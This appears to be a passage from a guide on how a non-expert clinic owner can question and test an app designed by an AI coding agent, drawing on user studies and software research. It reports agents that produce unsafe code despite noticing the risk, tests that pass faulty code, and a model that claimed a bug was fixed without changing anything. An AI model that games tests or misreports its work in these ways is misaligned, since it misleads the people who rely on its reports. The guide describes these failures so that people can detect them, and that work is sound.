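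She can also estimate how many decisions are missing from the list by asking for it twice, in separate conversations that both have access to the project. Suppose the first list has 20 decisions, the second has 18, and 12 appear on both. The second list then includes 60% of the decisions on the first. If it also includes 60% of all the decisions, there are 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 in total. The two lists together contain 26, so about four are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Here the estimate is probably too low, because the model is likely to overlook the same decisions both times.

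### When the owner misjudges the loss

The owner can't easily tell on her own whether she has underestimated a loss, so she needs someone else's view of the worst case. Her insurer may know what leaks have cost other clinics, and a patient can tell her how they would feel if their notes became public. If either describes a much worse loss than she had imagined, her figure is too low. She can also repeat the calculation with a loss ten times as large. If that changes the decision, she needs a better estimate before she skips the check.

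The loss can grow after she has sorted the list. A leak would do much more harm once the app has 2,000 patients who also pay through it than during a trial with 20. She should go back to the list whenever the app adds a kind of data, a group of users or an outside company.

She can also overestimate losses. If she marks almost every decision for checking, she is probably expecting serious losses from choices she could reverse in an hour. Boehm warns that a project can identify so many risks that people could spend years investigating them. If she can't afford every check, she can rank them by expected saving per dollar, which is 12 for the record review and 0.9 for the layout. If the money runs out before she reaches a choice that has a trigger, she can leave the feature it affects out of the app until she can pay for the check.

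## Asking the model questions that expose weak choices

The clinic owner has marked the app's record protection and backups for checking before any patient uses it. She can start by questioning the coding agent, which will take little more than an evening. Objecting to a design would tell her little, because models tend to back down when users object, whether or not the design is sound. She needs answers she can check against what she knows about the clinic or against other sources.

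The order of the questions matters too. A non-expert should write down her needs before she sees a proposal. She should then ask the model for alternatives, for the case against the option she prefers, and for whatever it assumed or left for her to decide, in that order. Finally, she should ask the same questions in a fresh conversation and compare the answers. Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence on non-experts, but there is some evidence on each step, mostly from software and question-answering.

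### Writing down needs before seeing a proposal

A first proposal can narrow what people consider next, an effect called *anchoring*. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) watched 18 pairs of software professionals spend up to 90 minutes designing a bicycle-parking app for a university campus. The pairs could use a language model as they liked, and 16 used it for the design. Many started from its answer, which saved them work but sometimes fixed the design early, and only three pairs asked for alternatives.

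The sessions ran from September 2023 to February 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now an old model. The researchers expect newer models to cause anchoring too, but they did not test this or measure whether anchoring made the designs worse.

Studies outside software have found similar effects. In an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people's judgements moved towards the AI's prediction whether it was right or wrong, and moved further under time pressure. In an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, described in *FocusGen* (2026) and *Inkspire* (2025), people who designed a chatbot avatar with an AI image generator had fewer and less varied ideas than those who searched for images or worked unaided. Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether such tools narrow people's ideas.

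One pair in the bicycle study drew up its own plan of the data the app would store, and only then asked the model for one to compare. The clinic owner can't draw up a plan like that, but she can write down what the app must do and what must never happen:

"Patients book from a phone or laptop. Each patient can read only her own notes. Two receptionists share one login. I can pay $60 a month. We can manage by phone for a day if the app stops working, but we must never lose the notes. I don't know which health-data rules apply to us."

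This gives her a standard that did not come from the agent. When she reads that backups run automatically, she can ask whether they would still exist if the server broke. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. Users who accepted few of the errors planted in a model's answers tended to read the task carefully before they started, while those who accepted many kept returning to the answers. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task first and to reject errors, so this doesn't show that reading first protects anyone.

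A full list of requirements could also backfire. Jackson and colleagues suspect that some pairs anchored on the model's first appealing suggestion because they had given it most or all of the requirements. But an agent can't allow for the shared login unless it has been told about it, so the owner should probably give it the whole list and ask for several designs instead of one.

Even though she has already seen the agent's design for her app, she can still write the list, give it to a fresh conversation that has no access to the project, and compare the new proposal with the existing design.

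### How the wording of a request changes the design

The owner's list states needs and leaves the technical methods to the agent. This distinction made a large difference in an experiment that Deng and colleagues ran after their audit of live apps. They took 70 of the flaws they had found, covering every cause except false technical assumptions, which are hard to reproduce. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

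The baseline was a mid-range model, GPT-5.6-Terra, with a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven set-ups changed one thing about the baseline. No request revealed the security rule at stake. The researchers ran each of the 70 tasks three times in each of the eight set-ups, for 1,680 runs in all.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| User asks for production-ready work | 11.0% |
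| Security instructions added to the agent | 11.9% |
| User asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| User tells the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Asking for something *production-ready*, meaning fit for real users, cut the rate by more than half. The owner can add that phrase to her request without understanding any code. Adding a ready-made set of security instructions to the agent worked about as well. The stronger model did no better than the mid-range one.

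Telling the agent to review its changes barely helped, and the small difference may be due to chance. Flaws that came from unstated security rules returned in 24.2% of runs with or without the review, compared with 6.1% when the user asked for production-ready work. Deng and colleagues still recommend asking for a review before publication, but with a request that names unfinished tasks, who can log in and what they can see, how the app handles what users type, and where it keeps passwords and keys. They did not test this more specific request.

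The detailed technical request did worst. It asked for the same feature as the short request but added technical instructions. After reading the records of the agent's work, the researchers concluded that these details made the agent follow the request more literally and left less room for its own judgement about security. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The researchers advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. The owner could easily supply such details by accident if she copied an expert-sounding prompt from a website.

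An app can still be unsafe even with good wording. Suppose an app has six features like those in the experiment, and each independently has an 11% chance of a flaw. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 50%, compared with 83% at the baseline rate. The experiment used only tasks that had already produced a flaw once, so the rates for ordinary features may be lower.

### Asking for alternatives

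Once the owner has written down her needs, she can ask the model: "Give me three different ways for patients to read their notes. Include one where I buy an existing service and one that keeps the notes out of the app. For each, tell me what would have to be true of my clinic for it to be the best choice."

The last sentence turns a technical comparison into questions about the clinic. The agent might reply that an existing service is best if nobody at the clinic can maintain an app, a custom app if no existing service fits how the clinic works, and paper if few patients want their notes online. The owner can't compare database designs, but she knows that nobody at the clinic can maintain an app.

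Asking which option is best is riskier. One pair in the study by Jackson and colleagues asked the model for the framework (a ready-made foundation for an app) with the widest support and the lowest learning curve. It named React Native, and they adopted it. As professionals, they could judge whether they had asked for the right things. If the clinic owner asks for the cheapest and simplest way to store notes, the agent may choose one that doesn't protect them, because she didn't ask for protection.

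The alternatives may also be less varied than they look. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Sun, 2025) found that generative models get stuck on familiar solutions, which limits the variety of their designs. All three options could be companies that rent out servers, for example. Naming two very different options in the request, as the owner does, should widen the choice. If the agent can't describe a realistic clinic for which an option would be best, that option is probably there to fill the list.

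### Asking for the case against

Once the owner prefers one option, she can ask the model: "Assume a specialist has examined this design and rejected it. Give her most serious reasons. For each, name the part of the design it concerns and tell me how someone could check whether she is right."

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing both sides helps people judge an answer they can't verify. High-school graduates each saw eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had answered half of the problems correctly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

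The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another also saw a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and a third saw a two-sided one. The fourth group saw the long text the model had generated while working on the problem, and the fifth saw a summary of that text.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
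|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Full working text | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the working text | 66% | 51% | 56% |

One-sided explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Two-sided explanations led them to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided format as the only one to do both, but in their figures the summary did too, to a smaller degree.

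The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between no explanation and a two-sided one is about seven answers and could easily be chance. Participants who said they could not solve a problem, who are the most like the clinic owner, judged 57% of the answers correctly with a two-sided explanation, 51% with a one-sided one and 47% with none. They did slightly better, at 59%, with the full working text. Participants who already knew the answer did worse with two-sided explanations than with none.

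A model that must produce objections will usually find some, even to a good design. In one example from the study, the AI answers a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer lists mistakes someone could make in such a calculation without identifying one in the answer. Similarly, "a hacker could attack the server" applies to every app the owner could choose, while "the server sends a record before anything checks who asked for it" describes a fault in this one that a programmer could confirm in minutes. The owner should also ask for the case against the options she rejected, because a list of drawbacks for one design doesn't show that another is better.

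She may not like getting a two-sided answer. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% of the two-sided ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites similar findings from earlier research, where methods that made people deliberate reduced overreliance but users rated them worse.

Questioning can also leave people surer without making them more accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then answered them again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a mistake in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Most of ChatGPT's first answers had been right, so there was little to correct.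 Participants also chose their own prompts, so the study can't isolate the effect of asking why an answer may be wrong.

### Sources and contradictions

When one of the agent's reasons rests on a fact about a law, a price or an outside company, the owner can ask for a link and the exact sentence that supports the claim. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of links in a larger experiment, in which 308 adults in the United States answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each. Participants saw prepared answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

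| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Links alone helped people reject wrong answers, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. (People agreed so often with wrong answers given without links or an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.) Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who open links may also be more careful in other ways. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but the owner can't assume that of an agent's links, so she has to open them and read the sentence.

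She can also look for contradictions, which often take no expertise to spot. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of the other wrong answers. The contradictions came with particular questions, so the questions may explain some of the difference.

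In the clinic's case, the agent might write in one answer that the backups protect the notes if the server fails, and in another that the backups are on the same server. If the owner reads the answers side by side, she can see that they can't both be true.

### Asking what the agent assumed or left to her

The agent's list of decisions should already include its assumptions about the clinic. The owner now needs to ask: "What must I do, now or later, to keep this design safe? What did you leave unfinished? Which risks did you notice but not fix? Name the file or setting for each."

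The question about risks comes from a finding in the replay experiment. Deng and colleagues read the records of the 434 runs in which a flaw had returned. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent had explicitly recognised the risk and still produced the unsafe code, often adding a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) names a closely related failure, *specification satisficing*, in which an agent considers a choice that would meet a requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable.

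A direct question gives the agent a chance to report such risks, although the replay experiment did not test whether it would. In the other 79% of the failing runs, the researchers found no sign that the agent recognised the risk, so asking would probably not reveal most flaws. Asking does suit the backups well. If the agent expects the owner to keep the backup folder out of her uploads, it has left her a task and may say so when she asks.

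It is better to ask about assumptions before the agent builds on them, as *CONTRA* (2026) argues. In one stage of *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of how well agents clarify what a client wants, the agent reads the client's materials and asks about anything unclear or missing. A simulated client confirms or corrects its interpretations. The owner can ask for the same: "Before you build, ask me whatever you need to know, a few questions at a time. If I can't answer one, tell me what you will assume."

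She can correct assumptions about her clinic but not always technical or factual ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one participant asked ChatGPT about a puzzle involving grains of rice on a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first and found the mistake only by checking a source.

### Asking again in a fresh conversation

Models can give different answers to the same question, so the owner should not rely on one answer. She can open a new conversation and paste in her list of needs and the same questions, leaving out the first answer so that it can't influence the second.

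Three pairs in the bicycle study looked for alternatives. In one pair, both partners separately gave the model similar prompts so that they could compare the results. Another pair entered the same prompt again, and the third erased the conversation and started over. When the owner repeats a question, the wording needs to stay the same, or she won't know whether a difference comes from the model or from her new wording.

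In the replay experiment, the agent attempted each of 560 combinations of a flaw and a set-up three times. In 123 of them, or 22.0%, the flaw returned in some attempts but not in others, so the same model could produce both safe and unsafe code from the same request and project.

But comparing the three versions would have missed any flaw that appeared in all of them. The published totals imply that this happened in between 63 and 103 of the 560 combinations, which is between a third and just under half of the combinations with at least one failure.

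The researchers could also recognise a flaw in the code, but the owner can't, so she has to compare descriptions instead. She could open two conversations with access to the project and ask in each: "Describe what happens, step by step, from when a patient taps 'My notes' to when the notes appear. Say what is checked at each step, and where." If the answers disagree about whether a check happens in the browser or on the server, she has found something for a programmer to look at.

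Many differences will be harmless. *CONTRA* describes an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, which has a model write several programs for one request and then asks the user about differences in their behaviour. Many of these questions are unnecessary. The owner can ignore a difference in button colour and follow up one that affects patients' notes.

Disagreement between the answers is a reason to check, but agreement is weak evidence that the design is sound. Some participants in the study by Kim and colleagues said they became more confident because ChatGPT gave the same answer several times. A fresh conversation still uses the same model, which can make the same mistake every time.

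### What questioning can't settle

Every answer still comes from the agent whose design is in doubt. If the agent never considered a rule, that rule may also be missing from its alternatives, its case against the design and its list of known risks. And if it replies that it has moved the record checks to the server, she can't tell from the conversation whether it has.

She can check some answers herself. She can look for the backups in the project folder and read the page of health-data rules that the agent cites. If the agent says it relies on her to keep the backups out of her uploads, she has found a serious weakness and can stop uploading the project that evening. If it only repeats that the records are secure, she has learned nothing new.

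## Testing a design without expert knowledge

The coding agent can say the clinic's patient records are secure even if they are not. The owner will learn more by trying to open a record she should not be able to see, because the result depends on the app, not on the agent's description.

In the invented example of 100 recommendations, a confident tone raised the chance that a recommendation was sound only from 80% to 82%. If a test exposed 80% of the unsound recommendations and never rejected a sound one, a recommendation that passed it would have about a 95% chance of being sound.

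Reading the agent's answer carefully is no substitute for testing the design. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The wrong answers included watering a snake plant every day and starting a blood-pressure drug at five times the correct dose. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Their trust in right and wrong answers differed greatly only after the researchers told them whether the answer they had seen was correct.

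### Turning a claim into a test

"Patient records are secure" is too vague to test. The owner first needs a narrower claim, such as "no patient can open another patient's notes". She then works out what she would see if that claim were false, sets up a situation where it would show, and checks for it.

She should write down the expected result before running the test, since an odd result is easy to explain away later. She also has to ask whether an unsound design would give a different result from a sound one. Searching the app's own pages for another patient's notes isn't a useful test, because she won't find them whether or not the design is sound.

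### Four tests for the clinic's app

The owner asks the agent for a trial copy of the app on a separate server, with invented patients and with text messages switched off. She should run her tests only on that copy. Trying to open other people's records on someone else's website could be illegal.

To test the record protection, she signs in as an invented patient and opens that patient's notes. She opens the browser panel that lists the page's requests, finds the one that fetched the notes, copies its address and pastes it into a new tab, where the bare text of the notes should appear. Then she signs in as a second patient in a different browser and pastes the same address there. In the app the agent built, the first patient's notes would appear again, because the server doesn't check who is requesting them.

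The tab in the first browser is a control. If the notes don't appear there, the address alone isn't enough to fetch them, so their absence from the second browser proves nothing and she would need a programmer for this test. She also needs to copy the request's address, not the page's. If she pastes the page's address, the code in the browser will hide the notes even though the server has already sent them. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, 261 of the 339 access-control flaws were in code that runs on the server, so testing only what the pages display can miss such flaws.

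A backup has to work when the original is gone. The owner notes how many patients the trial copy holds and what one of them booked yesterday. She then has the agent switch off the trial server, set up an empty copy of the app on another server and load last night's backup into it. In the clinic's design the backups are probably on the server that is now off, so the agent will have nothing to load. If she had left that server running, the restore would have succeeded and she would have missed the fault.

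The backups may also be public. To find out, she gives an invented patient an unusual name, waits for a nightly backup and the next upload of the project, and opens the project's web page in a browser where she isn't signed in. If the page opens, the project is public, so she downloads all the files and searches them for the name. She also looks for settings files that contain passwords or keys, since Deng and colleagues found that some users had uploaded those.

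Her last test is to enter far more bookings than she expects. If the clinic takes about 30 a day, she can have the agent write a short program that enters 2,000, then see for herself whether the calendar still opens quickly and whether any appointment is missing or duplicated. She should also choose some awkward cases, such as two patients booking the last slot of the day at the same moment. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of how models repair software, found that model-written tests often captured the general problem but left out the exact limits, settings or combinations of inputs that would expose it.

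| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open another patient's record | The server refused this request for this record | Other ways to reach the notes, such as search, downloads or the receptionists' pages |
| Restore yesterday's backup | The backup survives the loss of the server and contains the records she looked at | Later backups, records she didn't look at, and who else can read the files |
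| Read the published files | The name is not in the readable files that outsiders can download today | Older versions, compressed files, and keys she wouldn't recognise |
| Enter too many bookings | The trial server copes with this many, entered one after another | Many patients using the app at once, and the cost of their text messages |

Tests written by professionals also miss some errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced programmers' changes to open-source projects with changes written by models, then ran each project's own tests. Some wrong changes passed because no test covered the relevant behaviour. In one case GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, along with a claim that the bug was fixed.

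When every item in a sample passes, the owner can estimate how large a share of all the items could still be faulty. Deng and colleagues used the rule of thumb that if *n* randomly chosen items all pass, the share of faulty items could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. So if she opens 30 random records in the restored copy and all are complete, up to about 10% of the records could still be damaged.

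Lists of common faults can suggest further tests. WeLiveSecurity's *Is that new (vibe coded) app safe?* (2026), an article from the security company ESET, lists letting an attacker guess passwords without limit as one such fault. The owner could enter 50 wrong passwords for an invented patient and see whether the app ever makes her wait. She should also repeat all her tests after every repair, because repairs sometimes remove protections.

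### A trial run for a study

The owner can also pilot the model's study of back-pain exercises with ten patients before she enrols 40. She gives them the questionnaire and asks each one what they took the questions to mean. If some rate their current pain and others rate the worst pain of the week, she needs to reword the question. Even if only one patient in five misreads it, there is an 89% chance that her ten will include at least one who does.

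The pilot wouldn't reveal that the study lacks a comparison group, but testing the analysis on invented results could. She invents pain scores for 40 patients whose pain would have fallen from 7 to 4 without any treatment, and has the model analyse them by its planned method. If the analysis attributes the improvement to the exercises, the study can't distinguish a useful programme from a useless one. As a physiotherapist, she knows that back pain often improves on its own, so she can think of this case without knowing any statistics.

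### Checking a cited source

The owner can check the agent's claims about the outside world by reading. Suppose the agent cites a web page for its claim that text reminders cut missed appointments. She should open the page, find the passage that supports the claim, and see whether the conditions it describes match her own.

A cited page can be real and on the right subject without supporting the claim, so opening it is only the first step. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 models. Their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider, and it got worse when the models searched more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real sources in three models' answers to biomedical questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper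 in 15.9%. AI models judged the citations, and a second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

Other systems have done better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Du and colleagues in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. The owner can't tell whether a citation is accurate just by looking at it, so she has to find the passage it cites.

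Models also tend to drop the conditions that limit a finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models stated results more broadly than the originals, even when asked for accuracy, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The page about reminders might describe a hospital whose patients wait four months for an appointment and easily forget it. If the clinic's patients book a week ahead, reminders may help them much less.

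*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on what people gain by reading sources themselves. Each of 80 people judged whether 20 tricky claims were true. Some read passages from Wikipedia, and others read an explanation by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and was right on 78% of the claims. Overall, people judged 73% of claims correctly with the passages, 74% with the explanations and 59% without help. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanations. The table separates the claims that ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong.

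| What people read | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was right | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who read nothing. Adding the explanation to the passages seemed to reduce the passages' benefit, though with 16 people in each group that difference could be chance. The faster explanation may be good enough for a claim that matters little, but a claim about health-data law justifies the extra minute and a half it takes to read the passages.

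The problem persists with newer models. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, an explanation likewise weakened the benefit of links. People who opened a link spent about two minutes on a question, compared with about one minute for those who didn't.

Many users say they check sources, but few may do it regularly. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, reviewing the AI's sources was among the most commonly reported checks. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded 12 students using nine AI systems. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT, yet the students were satisfied with most of the systems. Citations can also mislead. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that they raised people's trust in an answer even when the researchers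 had picked them at random.

### Scanners and AI auditors

A *scanner* is a program that searches code or a running app for known kinds of fault. An *AI auditor* is a model prompted to look for security flaws. Both can find faults that the owner would never think to test for, but they also report many that aren't real.

Deng and colleagues ran four AI audits on each of the 200 apps, which produced 11,150 reports. Removing duplicates and flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 suspected flaws, of which 1,186 were real. That averages about eleven suspected flaws per app, about six of them real, and a non-expert couldn't have told which six from the descriptions.

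The agent that tried harmless attacks removed 838 of the 939 suspected flaws that the researchers eventually dropped, and 92% of the 1,287 that remained were real. The owner can use the same filter. She asks the auditor to merge duplicates, then to write harmless steps that would demonstrate each flaw on the trial copy and describe what she would see. If she follows the steps and another patient's notes appear, she needs no expertise to know that the flaw is real. After the repair, she repeats the steps.

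A flaw that the auditor can't demonstrate may still be real, because the attack may be too difficult for the auditor to carry out or may have no effect that the owner could see. If an undemonstrated flaw involves patients' data, money or another trigger for a check, the owner should save the report of it for a programmer. She can set the other undemonstrated flaws aside.

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditor usually finds flaws when they exist. Deng and colleagues tested their audit process on Juice Shop, a practice app with a list of known flaws, and found 95.7% of them. The process used four audits with specialist instructions, so a single audit with an ordinary request would probably find fewer. The full process took about 39 minutes of computing time per app.

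### Tests that the agent writes

Coding agents write their own tests, which are short programs that run part of an app and compare the result with an expected one. The agent chooses the expected results, so a report that all 140 of its tests passed is not outside evidence, though the owner may mistake it for that. Suppose the owner wants patients to cancel by noon the day before, but the agent assumes midnight. It may write midnight into both the app and the test, and the test will pass.

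In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five models. They collected short programs written by models that gave some wrong results, leaving out those with the most obvious faults. Each model then wrote tests either in a conversation that already contained the faulty program as the model's own work, or in a fresh conversation with only a description of the task. The tests caught about 14% of the faults in the first case and about 25% in the second. All five models did better in the fresh conversation.

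Several obvious remedies failed. Tests that a model wrote from both the program and the description were hardly better than tests from the program alone. Telling the model to reason step by step or to verify its tests produced more tests, but these still caught fewer faults than tests from the description. In most set-ups, the tests ran more than 95% of the program. This share is a common measure of test quality, but it didn't explain the difference.

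On one set of tasks, even tests based on deliberately vague descriptions caught more faults than tests based on the description and program together, by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The owner can therefore get useful tests from an everyday account of what her app should do.

Even so, tests written from a description missed three quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found a similar limit on detection, about 30%, although the models had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that would trigger the fault. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of tests that started from faulty code exposed the bug. Counting the tests that pass doesn't help either, because a test that checks for the wrong result passes on the faulty code, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for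 Regression Testing* (2026) points out.

These studies mostly used short tasks, but agents working on whole projects may behave similarly. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) had three agents write tests for 240 real projects. On average, the agents' tests scored higher than the projects' human-written tests on the usual measures, largely because the agents wrote more tests. Records of one model's reasoning suggested that it did not read projects in full and took its expected results from the existing code.

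Agents' tests also rely heavily on *mocks*, which are stand-ins for other parts of a system. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) warns that tests with mocks may be less effective at checking real interactions. A test of the clinic's reminders might replace the text-message company with a mock that always reports success, so the owner should also send a real message to her own phone.

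Models can write good tests when someone has told them what to look for. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), models received a description of each bug and its repair, and their tests caught 20 of 29 bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught five. The comparison favours the models, because the people who wrote the existing tests were not targeting those bugs.

The owner can give a model similar help by supplying the expected results. She pastes her list of needs into a new conversation without access to the project and asks for tests in plain words, each with its expected result. She corrects any that don't fit the clinic, such as one that assumes a midnight cancellation deadline, and then has the coding agent turn the tests into programs. If she keeps her own copy of the tests, she can later check that the agent hasn't changed an expected result to make a test pass.

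### Releasing the app in stages

Even after all these tests, the owner shouldn't move 900 patients to the app in one day. Deng and colleagues advise treating generated apps as prototypes and not exposing them casually to real users. This is their judgement from the audit, and they didn't test it. A staged release is a sensible way to follow their advice, because each stage limits the harm from any remaining fault.

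She might start with 20 patients who have agreed to try the app, and let them use it only to book appointments. The app would store their names and phone numbers, while their treatment notes stayed on paper. The receptionists would keep the old appointment book up to date so that the clinic could go back to it within an hour. She would set a review date four weeks ahead and write down what would make her stop sooner, such as a lost appointment or a patient who sees someone else's booking.

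A small trial mainly reveals common faults. If one booking in 100 goes wrong, 40 bookings have a 33% chance of including a bad one, and 300 have a 95% chance. After a trouble-free month, she could reasonably invite another 150 patients but not all 900.

People need feedback on outcomes to learn when to rely on a model. Real use gives the owner that feedback, but only about faults that patients notice, and a leak could go unnoticed with 20 patients as easily as with 900. Even if bookings go well, the treatment notes should stay out of the app until it has passed the test with the second patient and someone with the right expertise has examined how it would protect them.

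On the review date she decides whether to add patients, fix the app or go back to the old appointment book. If she sets no date, the trial may become permanent by default, because patients get used to the app and the receptionists stop keeping the book.

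## Getting a second opinion from another model or a person

Before any treatment notes go into the app, the clinic owner wants someone other than the coding agent to check how the app protects them. She could ask another company's model or pay a programmer, but she can't follow the technical reasoning of either, so she needs another way to decide how much to trust their answers.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that she can still have her own reasons for thinking one expert's case is better than the other's. He listed five possible sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of further experts, appraisals and credentials,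 the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### The five kinds of evidence, applied to an AI

Most of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, which only people in the field can verify. But a novice can still see how experts handle objections, and if one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also give this impression. Answering objections is very weak evidence of a model's knowledge, because a model can answer almost any objection fluently within seconds, whether or not the answer is right. The owner does better with *exoteric* statements, which she can verify herself, such as a claim that last night's backup is on a different server.

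Agreement between advisers is evidence only if they could have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand of them agreeing with him would add no evidence that he is right. Models that learned from much of the same text may be more like those followers than like independent engineers, so their agreement may add little.

A credential shows that experts in a field have examined someone and found them competent. A model has no licence to design medical software, so the nearest equivalents are test scores and ratings, which often come from another model. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that two models may agree on an answer that no specialist would accept. In its experiments, an ordinary leading model agreed poorly with the experts' consensus, and rewording its instructions did not close the gap.

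Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model's developer may earn a fee from the clinic, even though the model itself does not. If the company behind the agent also sells server space, the owner should ask someone else whether she needs as much as the agent's design calls for. Sycophancy can bias a model's advice in a similar way.

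Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but on that date anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. However, the right kind of record is hard to find. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a car mechanic. If the new brake pads work well, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

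The owner has mostly seen the agent fix visible faults, such as buttons that failed and now work. That is little evidence about protections she can't see. A good record on settled questions also may not carry over to disputed ones, and competent designers will often disagree about design decisions. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models mostly sided with the economists' consensus but did systematically worse where the economists disagreed.

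### An objection to Goldman

Levy accepts that people use these five kinds of evidence and that they are sensible, but he denies that they can help a novice who doesn't know whom to trust. For example, she can't tell whether the experts' agreement is independent unless she knows how much people in that field ought to rely on one another, and usually only people in the field know that. Philosophers call an expert who judges questions in someone else's field an *epistemic trespasser*. A novice who judges between experts does much the same with less knowledge, so Levy thinks her verdict is at least as unreliable. In his view, the five kinds of evidence only extend trust that a person already has, as when she trusts a university's graduates because she trusts the university. If she starts by trusting the wrong institutions, checking credentials won't help her.

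His main cases are long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which one side has worked hard to look credible and no layperson can run a decisive test. The clinic's problem is easier, because the owner can test the record protection herself. But the objection still applies to agreement between models, because she can't tell from two answers whether the models would make the same mistakes. It also suggests looking for a human expert among people recommended by someone she already has good reason to trust.

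### Whether an AI can be an authority

In philosophy, an *epistemic authority* is roughly a source that is much better placed than you to know about a subject and can help you learn about it. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems, such as those that read medical scans, qualify because authority depends on reliability, not on having beliefs or intentions.

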